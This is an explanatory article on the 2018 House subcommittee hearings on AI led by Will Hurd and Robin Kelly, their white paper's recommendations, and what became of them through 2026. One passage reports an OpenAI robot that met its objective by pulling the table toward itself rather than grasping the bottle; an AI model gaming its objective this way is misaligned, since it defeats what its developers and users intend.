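# Will Hurd, Robin Kelly and the 2018 "Rise of the Machines" report on AI

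## Who ran the 2018 House hearings on AI, and what did they hear?

*Rise of the Machines: Artificial Intelligence and its Growing Impact on U.S. Policy* is a 15-page white paper that two members of the US House of Representatives, Will Hurd and Robin Kelly, released on September 25, 2018. Its recommendations have no legal force. Hurd and Kelly had led three hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) between February and April of that year in the Subcommittee on Information Technology, part of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. Republicans had the majority in the House, so Hurd, a Texas Republican, chaired the subcommittee. Kelly, an Illinois Democrat, was the ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

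Hurd opened the first session, more than four years before ChatGPT's release, by explaining AI to his colleagues with the examples of Spotify song recommendations and digital assistants that report the weather. The session's transcript is Part I of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018).

Hurd had a degree in computer science and had worked as a CIA officer before he entered the House in 2015. He told one witness that his programming experience was in Fortran 77, a language from the 1970s. He later sat on the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. Kelly had served in the Illinois legislature before she won a special election to the House in 2013. Her district includes part of Chicago's South Side and the suburbs and farmland beyond it.

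### What the subcommittee could do

An oversight subcommittee monitors how the executive branch carries out the law and spends public money. It can call witnesses, question them under oath, press agencies for information and publish what it finds. It cannot make law on its own, set an agency's budget or order an agency to adopt a technology. Much of its influence comes from publicity, such as the committee's scorecards on federal computing.

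In 2014 Congress passed a law on how agencies buy and manage information technology. The House Oversight Committee then worked with the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, on a scorecard that grades agencies from A to F, as the committee explained in *The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) Scorecard 6.0* (2018). In the May 2018 edition, the committee's *OGR Biannual IT Scorecard* (2018), none of the 24 agencies earned an A, and only the Department of Defense got an overall F. The committee marked down nine agencies because their chief information officer (CIO) did not report to the head of the agency. It also gave the departments of Commerce, Defense and Justice an F in the category on funds for replacing old systems because they had not answered its request for information.

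A grade carries no penalty, but agencies may well have cared about it. Since the previous edition, three more agencies had made their CIO report to the agency's head or deputy, as the committee wanted.

Hurd meant to use the scorecard for AI as well. At the February hearing he announced that the committee would start asking CIOs what they were doing to introduce AI into their operations, probably in round six of the scorecard. Round six, the May edition, had no AI category, and the House Oversight Committee's *OGR’s Biannual FITARA Scorecard (Dec. 2018 edition)* (2018) did not include AI among the graded laws. But Hurd had promised to ask CIOs about AI, not to grade them on it, so the committee could have asked at a hearing without the scores showing it.

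### What Hurd and Kelly wanted from AI

In February, Hurd said that dominance in AI was "a guaranteed leg up in the realm of geopolitics and economics", and he wanted the series to establish what the United States had to do to stay ahead of other countries. In March, in Part II of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018), he argued that AI should make every dealing with the federal government quicker, cheaper and more secure. He described staff who spent their days helping constituents get veterans' benefits or sort out Social Security. He admitted that he had expected to find little AI in the agencies and said the witnesses were about to prove him wrong.

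Kelly spent most of her February statement on who builds AI and what data they feed it. Banks were already using AI to decide on loans, governments to decide on benefits and courts to decide whom to release. "If the data provided is biased, the conclusions will likely be biased," she said. Her main example was an investigation by the news organization ProPublica into software that some judges used to predict reoffending. ProPublica found that Black defendants were twice as likely as white defendants to be labeled higher-risk and then not reoffend. Kelly thought a more diverse workforce would catch more of these errors, and noted that African Americans and Hispanics made up 27 percent of the population but 11 percent of technology-sector employees.

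By April, Kelly had turned to privacy. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users, and Kelly said in Part III of the House Oversight Committee's *Game Changers* (2018) that consumers "need and deserve new protections". She also cited studies of how many jobs automation might destroy and asked Congress to prepare help for affected workers.

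Hurd and Kelly differed, but their concerns overlapped. In his April statement, Hurd listed bias, privacy, ethics and the future of work as challenges, along with faked video and AI-assisted cyberattacks. Kelly devoted her March statement to American leadership, which she said the Trump administration was endangering through hostility to immigrants and a proposed 21.2 percent cut in research spending outside the Defense Department. She also said the budget would cut the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, by almost 29 percent from its 2017 level. But James Kurose of the NSF told the subcommittee that, with an addendum, the request came to $7.5 billion, the same as Congress had enacted for 2017.

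### Twelve witnesses

| Hearing | Witness | Main request or advice |
|---|---|---|
| February 14: industry and academia | Amir Khosrowshahi, Intel | Open up government data and regulate with a light touch |
| | Charles Isbell, Georgia Tech | Teach computing to everyone and make algorithms inspectable |
| | Oren Etzioni, Allen Institute for AI | Regulate uses of AI, and leave the field itself alone |
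| | Ian Buck, NVIDIA | Fund research, open federal data and get every major agency to invest in AI |
| March 7: federal agencies | John Everett, DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency) | Start from an agency's actual problem and count the lifetime cost of any AI solution |
| | Keith Nakasone, General Services Administration | Use shared contracts and pilot projects to bring AI into agencies |
| | James Kurose, NSF | Keep paying for long-term basic research |
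| | Douglas Maughan, Department of Homeland Security | Involve the physical and social sciences in AI research, as well as computer science |
| April 18: public policy | Gary Shapiro, Consumer Technology Association | Set national goals and keep regulation light and flexible |
| | Jack Clark, OpenAI | Measure AI progress and develop shared norms for its use |
| | Terah Lyons, Partnership on AI (a nonprofit with company and civil-society members) | Work out best practices with industry, researchers and the public |
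| | Ben Buchanan, Harvard | Protect personal data and study AI's effects before they become urgent |

The industry witnesses in February wanted public money and public data, and as little regulation as possible. Etzioni argued that Congress should regulate particular products, such as self-driving cars or a talking Barbie that collects what a child tells it, because nobody can say where software stops and AI begins. He also wanted to require bots to identify themselves as AI. Khosrowshahi opposed that requirement, comparing it to California's cancer warnings, which had spread to so many products that they no longer informed anyone. The panel also disagreed about whether the law should require transparency. Isbell wanted outsiders to be able to examine an algorithm's training data and the reasons for its decisions, while Etzioni thought a legal requirement would be a mistake.

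Kelly got strong support for her concern about biased data. Isbell recalled that when he was at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's AI laboratory in the 1990s, a friend working on face recognition told him that he was breaking everyone's software, because the researchers had built it on pictures of people with much lighter skin. They fixed the problem once they noticed it, but Isbell said a team can go for decades without noticing. Etzioni agreed that bias was serious but said that human judges are biased too, and that a system only has to improve on them. That is a fair test for a tool that advises a judge, but someone has to measure the error rates of both the tool and the judges first.

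The March witnesses made fewer requests, perhaps because officials who work for a president can hardly ask Congress for more than the president's budget does. When Stephen Lynch, a Massachusetts Democrat, asked whether more money would help, Everett replied that DARPA supported the budget request. Kurose said the NSF was spending $122 million on core AI research and had left unfunded another $174 million in proposals rated competitive or highly competitive. This was the best evidence of unmet need at any of the hearings, though it came from the agency that would spend the money. Paul Mitchell, a Michigan Republican, responded by asking whether any of the four witnesses would turn down extra money, and none said they would.

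The sharpest disagreement at the April hearing was over personal data. Shapiro thought customers should be free to trade information for services, as he did for his grocery store's coupons, as long as companies explained the exchange clearly. Buchanan said an organization that can't protect data shouldn't collect it. He also described technical ways to use data while protecting privacy, including differential privacy, which lets a researcher learn about a group without learning much about any member of it.

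Buchanan used Congress as an example. Every member is asked whether they have committed a crime, but flips a coin before answering. If it lands heads, the member tells the truth. If it lands tails, the member flips again and answers "yes" on heads and "no" on tails. A single "yes" doesn't prove guilt, because it may have come from the coin, but the total can still be used to estimate how many members are guilty. If a share *p* of the members are guilty, the share answering yes will be about *p*/2 + 1/4, so a result of 30 percent yes implies that about 10 percent are guilty. Buchanan said companies seldom used such methods, partly because they take great skill and partly because some companies want to see the data.

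### The forecasts

Kurose distinguished narrow AI from general AI for the subcommittee. Narrow AI does one task, such as recognizing speech or classifying images. General AI would apply what it learned in one setting to another, and would eventually grasp intent and meaning. He said an 18-month-old child can do this, but it remained a "grand challenge" for machines. Etzioni had made the same point in February, saying that engineers had to train every new system almost from scratch on millions of examples. A system that could handle many tasks without retraining would be a major breakthrough, he said, but was very far off.

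Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican who had once worked at the same MIT laboratory as Isbell, asked the February panel how many years it would be until a machine passed the Turing test. A computer passes the test if it converses so well that a judge takes it for a human.

Khosrowshahi answered "Twenty-plus." Isbell joked that it would happen the day after he died. Etzioni called the test a measure of "human gullibility" and expected machines to pass it much sooner than that. He put true human-level intelligence 20 to 25 years off and beyond, "effectively beyond the foreseeable future". Buck agreed with his colleagues and compared the matter to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. When Massie pressed him for a figure, he said "decades". In April, Hurd asked Lyons about the next technical milestone. She named systems that could take on more general tasks, which she personally thought were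 "probably decades" away.

Machines passed the Turing test about seven years after Massie's question. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports experiments from 2025 that followed Alan Turing's original design. An interrogator texted with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then chose which one was human. The researchers analyzed 1,023 games played by 126 students and 158 paid online participants. If interrogators cannot tell the difference, they should pick the machine half the time. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in 73 percent of its games, well above chance, Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B in 56 percent, and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, in 23 percent. In a later round with 15-minute conversations, they picked the newer GPT-5 59 percent of the time.

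Both leading models got those scores because they were told to play an introverted young person who uses slang. With only a basic prompt, GPT-4.5 fell to 36 percent and LLaMa to 38 percent.

Etzioni was therefore right about the timing and partly right about gullibility. Nearly a quarter of interrogators took ELIZA for the human, some of them because it seemed too rude to be an AI. Most interrogators made small talk, and only about 12 percent of games included questions on knowledge or reasoning. But gullibility alone cannot explain how GPT-4.5 beat real people in direct comparisons. Benjamin Bergen, one of the two researchers, describes the test better in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, where he says it is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness".

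The longer forecasts have also held up badly. Etzioni gave 20 to 25 years for human-level intelligence, and nobody can judge that forecast until 2038 at the earliest. But he and Lyons also described a milestone, a system that moves between tasks without retraining. Lyons thought this was decades away, but it took only a few years, and large language models now do it routinely. In the Turing-test experiments, a page of written instructions was enough to turn GPT-4.5 from a poor impostor into one that beat real people.

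### Safety, measurement and export controls

General AI seemed far away, so safety took up little of the three afternoons. Buchanan raised it most directly. He said in April that the phrase "AI safety" makes people think of the Terminator, but that the real problem was usually subtler, "though the risk is still quite severe". He also said researchers had "barely scratched the surface" of the work needed. Lyons said that AI systems had to remain safe and aligned with human values, and that her organization had set up a working group on AI in safety-critical uses.

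When Hurd asked about software that predicts crime, Clark described a robot that OpenAI had trained to reach for a water bottle. OpenAI expected the robot to pick the bottle up, but it learned to pull the whole table toward itself. It had met the objective its trainers set, though not in the way they wanted. Researchers call the problem of making an AI system act as its developers and users intend "alignment". Clark said crime-prediction software might go wrong in the same way without anyone being able to see it.

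Clark mainly asked the government to measure AI, which he called a "measurement moonshot". Agencies would track what AI systems could do and run competitions to find out more, which would warn the country before a dangerous capability did harm. He had a precedent in DARPA's races for driverless cars. Everett had told the subcommittee in March that no car finished the 132-mile desert course in 2004 and that five finished the following year. Such a contest speeds up the technology as well as measuring it, which is a problem if the purpose is to get a warning, but nobody at the hearing brought this up. Clark's proposal was still more concrete than anything else the subcommittee heard on safety. No witness suggested in oral testimony that a developer should need permission before releasing a powerful system.

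Darrell Issa, a California Republican, asked about weapons. The United States had strict export controls on satellites and nuclear technology with both civilian and military uses, and he wanted to know whether the Commerce Department needed the same authority over AI. Clark called this a question of "existential importance" but said such controls "do not really apply here", because AI ran on consumer hardware and consisted of software and mathematics that students learn in high school all over the world. He wanted international norms instead, and research into guarantees about how AI systems behave. Issa, unpersuaded, mentioned North Korea's nuclear program and said he might have a different view of export controls.

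Buck had already pointed to a weakness in Clark's answer when he testified in February that training a system to recognize vehicles took about a day on NVIDIA's processors and would take months without them. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China. This gave export officials a physical product to control, but the software and mathematics Clark had in mind remained as hard to contain as he had said.

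## What did the white paper recommend, and did its evidence support it?

Hurd and Kelly (2018) began *Rise of the Machines* with the worry that had opened the hearings. They wrote that American leadership in AI was "no longer guaranteed" and that an authoritarian country such as Russia or China might overtake the United States. If that happened, they argued, the United States would lose economic growth and its advantage in cybersecurity, and governments with little interest in the ethics of autonomous weapons would lead in building them. They then discussed four challenges that AI raises at home (workforce effects, privacy, bias and malicious use) before turning to what the government should do.

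Hurd and Kelly modeled their approach on how the government regulated the internet in the 1990s, when Congress passed a few framework laws and the Clinton administration mostly left the industry alone. For AI, the government would first ask whether existing law covers a risk to consumers or public safety. If it does, the government would ask whether that law is good enough. If existing law doesn't cover the risk, the government would ask whether to change the law or add to it. Hurd and Kelly also wanted "a widely agreed upon standard" for measuring the safety and security of AI products before any new regulation.

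That order makes sense because a regulator that can't measure safety can't tell whether a rule has improved it. But Hurd and Kelly set no deadline and did not say who had to agree, so an argument about measurement could delay a rule for years while people were getting hurt.

### The recommendations

Their main recommendations were these:

- Congress should steadily increase federal research spending, at agencies including the NSF, DARPA and the National Institutes of Health.
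- Federal, state and local agencies should work with employers, unions and educators on retraining, and the federal government should pay to train its own workforce in AI.
- Federal agencies should review how privacy law applies to AI and update their regulations where necessary.
- Agencies that use AI to make consequential decisions about people should ensure that the algorithms are "accountable and inspectable".
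- The government should support work on safety standards, with a leading role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and measurements.
- The Senate should pass the OPEN Government Data Act, which would make all non-sensitive federal data public.
- The government should hold a prize competition modeled on DARPA's races for driverless cars.

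Hurd and Kelly called research funding their chief recommendation but gave no figure. Kelly had asked the February panel for one. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Etzioni suggested "much more than China". Khosrowshahi said he did not know the exact numbers, but thought an extra $3 billion would be "hugely effective".

On the day of the release, Hurd told reporters that the country needed a national AI strategy, according to FedScoop's *Reps. Hurd, Kelly call for Congress to show AI more attention*. He also wanted the United States to lead on international ethical standards, so that any country that broke them would face pressure. Neither idea is among the paper's recommendations.

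### Research spending

The case for more research money rested mainly on two figures. The United States spent $497 billion on research and development (R&D) in 2015, and China's commitment to funding R&D rose 200 percent from 2000 to 2015. "Rise of the Machines" credits both figures to the National Science Board, which oversees the NSF. Both cover R&D of every kind and include companies' spending as well as the government's, although Hurd and Kelly offered the $497 billion as an example of the government's commitment.

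The white paper's figure for China, a 200 percent rise in spending, is also wrong, and it badly understates the trend Hurd and Kelly were warning about. The volume they cited, the National Science Board's *Science & Engineering Indicators 2018* (2018), shows China's spending rising from $33.0 billion in 2000 to $408.8 billion in 2015, adjusted for purchasing power. That is a twelvefold increase, or about ninefold after inflation, while a 200 percent rise is only a tripling.

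But the totals understated the US lead in basic research, which the witnesses most wanted Congress to fund. China spent 5 percent of its R&D money on basic research and the United States 17 percent, according to the National Science Board's *The Rise of China in Science and Engineering* (2018). That works out to roughly $20 billion for China and $84 billion for the United States.

In a February statement, the National Science Board (2018) expected China to pass the United States in R&D by the end of the year if current trends continued. Hurd and Kelly quoted this forecast correctly, but on the next page they described their chart of R&D spending as showing China's "investment in AI". Roll Call, a Washington newspaper, went further with the headline *China Will Close Artificial Intelligence Gap by End of 2018, Lawmakers Warn* (2018). HPCwire, a trade publication on high-performance computing,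 noted that the paper tied leadership in AI "broadly to national R&D spending". China did not pass the United States even in total R&D that year, and the board's later figures for 2019 still showed the United States ahead.

The subcommittee's own transcripts contained better evidence that dealt directly with AI. Shapiro had testified in April that China planned to build a $150 billion AI industry by 2030 and had announced a $2 billion AI research park in Beijing. Kurose had given a figure for the competitive AI proposals that the NSF was leaving unfunded. Hurd and Kelly used none of these figures.

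### How many jobs?

Hurd and Kelly cited three estimates of AI's effect on jobs, and each measures something different.

The highest, 47 percent, came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne at Oxford in 2013. They estimated the probability that computers could do the work of each of 702 occupations, then added up the American jobs in those with a high probability. This is an estimate of what machines might become able to do over perhaps a decade or two. It does not predict how many people will lose their jobs, because that also depends on what the machines cost, what the law allows and whether customers accept them.

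In 2017, the McKinsey Global Institute estimated that up to a third of workers in the United States and Germany may need to find a new occupation by 2030 if companies adopt automation quickly. Someone who changes occupation still has a job, though perhaps a worse one. Hurd and Kelly wrote that the impact "may even be higher" according to the Oxford study, but the two estimates aren't comparable, because Frey and Osborne counted jobs that a machine might be able to do and McKinsey counted people who would have to change occupation.

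The 14 percent came from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Its researchers looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing, instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike. This method produces a lower estimate of the jobs at high risk, because two bookkeepers, for example, may do different tasks, and one of them may do many that a computer can't. Hurd and Kelly presented the figure as an example of AI's capacity to "improve and increase jobs", but a lower estimate of the jobs at risk is not evidence that AI will create new ones. They also left out that the OECD expected substantial changes to another 32 percent of jobs.

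Hurd and Kelly's only evidence of job creation was a study by the consultancy Deloitte of 140 years of British census data, which found that technology had created more jobs than it had destroyed. This gives some reason for optimism, but a total for 140 years doesn't show how long displaced workers were out of work. Buchanan had raised this problem in April, when he told the subcommittee about two studies, by MIT economists as he recalled, in which lost jobs were not replaced as quickly as theory predicted. Hurd and Kelly cited his testimony on job losses but didn't mention the studies.

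Retraining is a sensible response to any of these estimates if it works, but Hurd and Kelly cited no evidence on which programs are effective. In April, according to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, Clark had warned that he had no good economic model of what happens to jobs when a new industrial robot arrives in a manufacturing region. Without one, he said, the government could not direct retraining money to where it would make a difference.

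### What ProPublica found

For evidence of bias, Hurd and Kelly relied on a ProPublica investigation that Kelly had described correctly at the February hearing, but this time they misstated its finding. They wrote that African Americans were almost twice as likely as whites to be labeled higher-risk, "despite the fact" that those labeled high-risk did not go on to commit another crime. This reads as if none of those labeled high-risk reoffended, when most of them did.

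ProPublica's reporters had obtained the risk scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime within two years. Among those not charged again, the software had labeled 45 percent of Black defendants higher-risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants.

Northpointe, which developed the software, replied that its score treated the two groups alike. Among defendants labeled higher-risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended. A judge could therefore interpret the label in much the same way for either group.

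Both sides could be right, because they were measuring different things. ProPublica measured what share of the people who did not reoffend had been given a bad score, while Northpointe measured what share of the people with a bad score reoffended. An invented example shows how a score can pass Northpointe's test and fail ProPublica's. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 people, and 500 people reoffend in group A and 300 in group B. In each group, the score flags 70 percent of the reoffenders, and 60 percent of the people it flags reoffend.

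| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffenders flagged (70 percent) | 350 | 210 |
| Everyone flagged (60 percent of whom reoffend) | about 583 | 350 |
| People wrongly flagged | about 233 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 47 percent | 20 percent |

Someone in group A who will never commit another crime is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone like that in group B. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends, *c* the share of reoffenders the score catches, and *v* the share of flagged people who reoffend, then the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is

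*p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *c*.

When *c* and *v* are the same for both groups but *p* is not, the result must differ between the groups, unless the score never flags anyone wrongly. Alexandra Chouldechova published this finding in 2016, and Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved a closely related one the same year.

A court could equalize the wrongful flags instead, but the score would then miss more reoffenders in group A. To lower that group's rate of wrongful flags to 20 percent while keeping the flags 60 percent accurate, the score could flag only 250 people in the group. It would catch 150 of the 500 reoffenders, down from 350.

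Hurd and Kelly attribute bias to incomplete or skewed data. Bad data may well affect these scores, since criminal charges depend on whom the police catch, but the gap in the example appears even if every record is perfect. Someone has to decide which mistakes matter more. Buchanan had told Hurd in April that much of the work of detecting bias is defining it, but Hurd and Kelly did not pass this on to the agencies they were advising.

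### The dispute over transparency

Hurd and Kelly proposed transparency as the remedy for bias, which Isbell and Etzioni had disagreed about in February. Isbell supported disclosing training data because it is useful to know, for example, that a medical AI learned to detect heart attacks mostly in men. He also said that explaining why an applicant is high-risk is more useful than giving only the verdict, and leaves less room for abuse.

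Etzioni also liked transparent systems, but he didn't want a law requiring them. According to the House Oversight Committee's transcript, he asked the members to imagine two systems for diagnosing disease, one highly transparent and 80 percent accurate, the other less transparent and 99 percent accurate. He then asked which one they would choose for themselves or their child.

Most parents would choose the system that is 99 percent accurate, but they would want to know that the figure held for patients like their child. That is why Isbell asked about the training data. Disclosing that data doesn't make a system less accurate, so Etzioni's dilemma applies only to explanations. The dilemma is strongest in medicine, where doctors usually learn eventually whether a diagnosis was right. But a judge who keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have reoffended, so courts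 can't fully check a risk score by its results.

Buchanan made a similar distinction in April. He could imagine not caring how a system detects cancer as long as it does so very well, but he thought explanations were vital where bias was a concern. He also pointed out that companies often keep sentencing software secret. Outsiders can't examine such a system even if it is simple enough to explain.

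Hurd and Kelly took Isbell's side and quoted him at length. They did not mention Etzioni's objection, though they cited him on privacy. They also asked for less than Isbell had, because their recommendation covered only consequential decisions about people made by government agencies. It would not cover a bank's loan software, which Kelly had named as a concern in February. It might well cover diagnosis in a veterans' hospital, which would then face the choice Etzioni had described.

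"Rise of the Machines" also didn't explain who should do the inspecting. Isbell partly answered this in later House testimony, saying that developers could call in outside experts because people who design algorithms can't be expected to know medicine, banking and criminal justice as well. Inspection alone would not have settled the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe, because the error rates were already public and the two sides disagreed about which ones mattered.

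### Malicious use

Hurd and Kelly took much of their material on malicious use from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a report that OpenAI wrote with other organizations in February 2018. It warned that AI would make cyberattacks more effective, better targeted and harder to trace. They also borrowed its division of threats into digital, physical and political security. Their example of a physical threat was an experiment in which researchers used a few stickers to make a driverless car's software misread a stop sign. Their examples of political threats were faked videos and AI that could identify the people most likely to believe disinformation.

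These examples held up better than a statistic in the same part of the paper, which said that 62 percent of security experts in a 2017 survey expected attackers to use AI within a year. Cylance, a security firm that sold AI-based protection, had surveyed people at a hacking conference. That year had passed by the time the paper came out in September 2018, and Hurd and Kelly cited a short *Wall Street Journal* news item as evidence that such attacks had begun.

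The House Oversight Committee's announcement, *Chairman Hurd and Ranking Member Kelly Release New Report on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), promised "concrete recommendations" on all four challenges. On malicious use, the white paper advised only that the government should consider how people might use AI to do harm, and prepare for it. A client summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Policymakers Focusing in on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), said that the paper made no recommendations on the subject.

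Hurd and Kelly could have taken more from Clark's testimony. He had proposed new norms for publishing research, and wanted researchers to assess a technology's dangers along with its benefits. They did adopt his idea of competitions, but only to speed up innovation, not to give early warning of dangerous capabilities.

### What the paper left out

Hurd and Kelly said at the start that all their examples came from narrow AI. Their four challenges did not include accidents or the possibility of people losing control of an AI system.

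There was a good case for leaving general AI out of the paper in 2018. The witnesses who gave a date had put it decades away. The subcommittee's job was to oversee agencies, which were buying narrow AI. Talk of machines escaping human control would also have made the paper easier to dismiss. Hurd said in April that when he asked people around the Capitol what AI was, the older ones described HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and the younger ones described the robot in *Ex Machina*.

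Hurd and Kelly did give safety some attention. They wanted standards for measuring it, and they urged the Trump administration to follow the recommendations of three Obama administration reports on AI. One was a research plan whose goals, as Akin Gump listed them, included ensuring "the safety and security of AI systems". Hurd and Kelly therefore endorsed safety research, but readers would have had to look up that plan to know it.

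An AI system doesn't have to be general to cause an accident. Clark's table-pulling robot had a single task, and Buchanan had called the risk of accidents severe even without a Terminator. On March 18, 2018, between the second and third hearings, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. Hurd and Kelly discussed driverless cars as a target for hackers and as a success for prize competitions, but did not mention her death, an omission that no forecast about general AI can justify.

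Even general AI was a respectable subject in Congress by then. On June 26, 2018, two subcommittees held a hearing on how it differed from narrow AI and what research was under way to build it, according to the House Science Committee's staff memo *Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Hurd and Kelly counted that hearing among the congressional hearings on AI. Lyons had told them that her organization's members disagreed about when more general systems would arrive. Hurd and Kelly could have asked an agency to watch for signs of progress without committing themselves to a date.

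None of the early coverage objected to the paper limiting its conclusions to narrow AI. HPCwire reported the limit without discussing it, and Roll Call, FedScoop and Akin Gump did not mention it. HPCwire's writer thought it would probably be wrong to call the paper alarmist, "but it certainly is full of worry".

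## What became of the recommendations, and what did Kelly do next?

Congress acted on one recommendation within three months. The Senate passed the OPEN Government Data Act on December 19, 2018, as part of a larger bill on how agencies use evidence. The House agreed to the Senate's version two days later, and President Trump signed it on January 14, 2019. Hurd and Kelly deserve little of the credit, because the House had already passed the bill in November 2017 and President Obama had ordered agencies in 2013 to make their data open by default.

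Agencies were slower to carry out the law. In December 2020 the House was still asking them to do so in *H. Res. 1250* (2020), a resolution by Hurd and Kelly. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf, did not issue its main guidance on the law until January 2025.

### Research spending

The exact growth in federal spending on AI research since 2018 is unknown because agencies did not report it separately that year. According to NITRD, the federal program that coordinates computing research, they began doing so with the budget request for fiscal year 2020, after Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019. The trade publication MeriTalk reported that the first request for AI research was $973.5 million, excluding defense.

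| Fiscal year | AI research outside the Pentagon |
|---|---|
| 2020, enacted | about $1.1 billion |
| 2021, requested | $1.5 billion |
| 2024, actual | $3.1 billion |
| 2025, estimated | $3.3 billion |
| 2026, requested | $2.2 billion |

The first two rows come from NITRD's *AI R&D Investments Dashboard*. The other three are the totals in the budget supplement by NITRD (2026) minus the Pentagon's share. With the Pentagon included, the government spent about $4.2 billion in 2025.

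Spending therefore roughly tripled in five years, before adjusting for inflation, but some of that growth may come from how agencies label projects. The totals include projects that are mainly about something else, such as managing large datasets, if agencies judge that part of the work advances AI. Those projects made up 39 percent of the 2021 request and 52 percent of the 2025 estimate. Research that is primarily about AI grew more slowly, from $912 million to about $1.6 billion.

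The 2026 request would have cut the civilian total by about a third, and the NSF's AI research from $890 million to $517 million. Congress mostly rejected or softened that year's proposed cuts to research and education, according to Harvard's *President Trump Releases FY27 Budget Request* (2026). The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) puts Trump's 2027 request for the whole NSF at $4.0 billion, $4.8 billion less than Congress gave it for 2026. Kelly had objected to much milder proposed cuts in March 2018.

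The White House wants more AI in science, and its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, promised $5 billion for it, according to Scientific American's *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (2026). But the money is to come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies, so much of it might otherwise have funded other research.

### NIST and its AI center

NIST got the leading role that Hurd and Kelly wanted for it. In January 2021 Congress told it to write a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI, and NIST published the AI Risk Management Framework two years later. An organization that follows the framework assigns responsibility for AI risks, works out where a system could do harm, measures those risks and acts on them. But the framework does not set a score that a system must reach, so a company can follow it conscientiously and still not know how safe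 is safe enough. It therefore falls short of the agreed standard for measuring safety that Hurd and Kelly wanted before any new regulation.

A separate center at NIST handles testing. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put its budget at $11 million and the request for 2027 at $28 million. With the increase, CAISI would lead US testing of commercial AI systems, including for cybersecurity, chemical weapons and biological weapons threats, and would examine the most advanced Chinese models. The House Science Committee gave the new total as $27 million and said the extra money would support 34 more staff.

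This is the closest the government has come to the "measurement moonshot" that Clark asked for in 2018, though $11 million is a small sum for one. The same budget would cut NIST as a whole from $1.18 billion to $854 million, not counting projects that members of Congress had added. Hurd has since proposed a permit system that would give NIST a much bigger job.

### Agencies' decisions about people

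Hurd and Kelly wanted the algorithms used in consequential government decisions to be accountable and open to inspection. OMB issued rules on this in March 2024, under President Biden. Before an agency used AI in a way that affected people's rights or safety, it had to assess the likely effects and test the system in realistic conditions. For systems that affected rights, it also had to look for and reduce discrimination, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, and give them a way to appeal.

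The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025. Its version covers "high-impact" AI and keeps the requirements for testing, impact assessments, human oversight and appeals. It drops the specific duty to find and reduce algorithmic discrimination, the problem that first led Kelly to the subject. Both versions let officials waive requirements. Agencies have become somewhat more accountable for their algorithms, but the algorithms are hardly easier to inspect because neither version gave outsiders a right to examine a system's training data or individual decisions.

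### Privacy, retraining and prizes

On privacy, Hurd and Kelly had asked only that agencies review existing law. Their 2020 resolution went further, calling on congressional committees to "advance Federal privacy reforms". The House Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Kelly served, approved a broad privacy bill by 53 votes to 2 in July 2022. The bill would have made large companies assess the harm their algorithms might do, but the full House never voted on it.

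Industry has also asked for a comprehensive federal privacy law. Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, told the successor to Hurd's subcommittee in September 2025 that the country needed one, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Shaping Tomorrow* (2025). She also wanted a ten-year pause in enforcing state AI laws. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker was still asking for a federal framework covering privacy in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations* (2026).

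Retraining has made the least progress. Congress passed a law in October 2022 to teach federal purchasing staff about AI, which covers a small part of what Hurd and Kelly proposed for the government's own workforce. Retraining for other workers has mostly stayed at the proposal stage. In September 2026 Mark Kelly, an Arizona senator not related to Robin Kelly, introduced a bill that would make the companies that gain most from AI pay into a fund for workers (Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026).

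In 2023 DARPA announced a prize competition like the one the report had recommended, a two-year contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in software. A team led by Georgia Tech won the $4 million first prize in August 2025. DARPA had been running prize contests since 2004, so it did not need Hurd and Kelly's recommendation to hold this one.

### The 2020 papers and resolution

After the white paper, Hurd and Kelly promised a bipartisan national strategy on AI in October 2019, which they developed with the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank. There was some demand for such a strategy. In a July 2020 news report, Martijn Rasser of the Center for a New American Security called Congress's work on AI "very much piecemeal". The report was republished under Kelly's name as *Congress Pushes Piecemeal AI Bills, Two Lawmakers Press Cohesive Strategy* (2020).

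The Bipartisan Policy Center held meetings with experts from business, universities, civil society and government. It then published four papers, on the workforce, national security, research and ethics, according to its summary of the plan. It wrote the national security paper with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in consultation with Hurd and Kelly.

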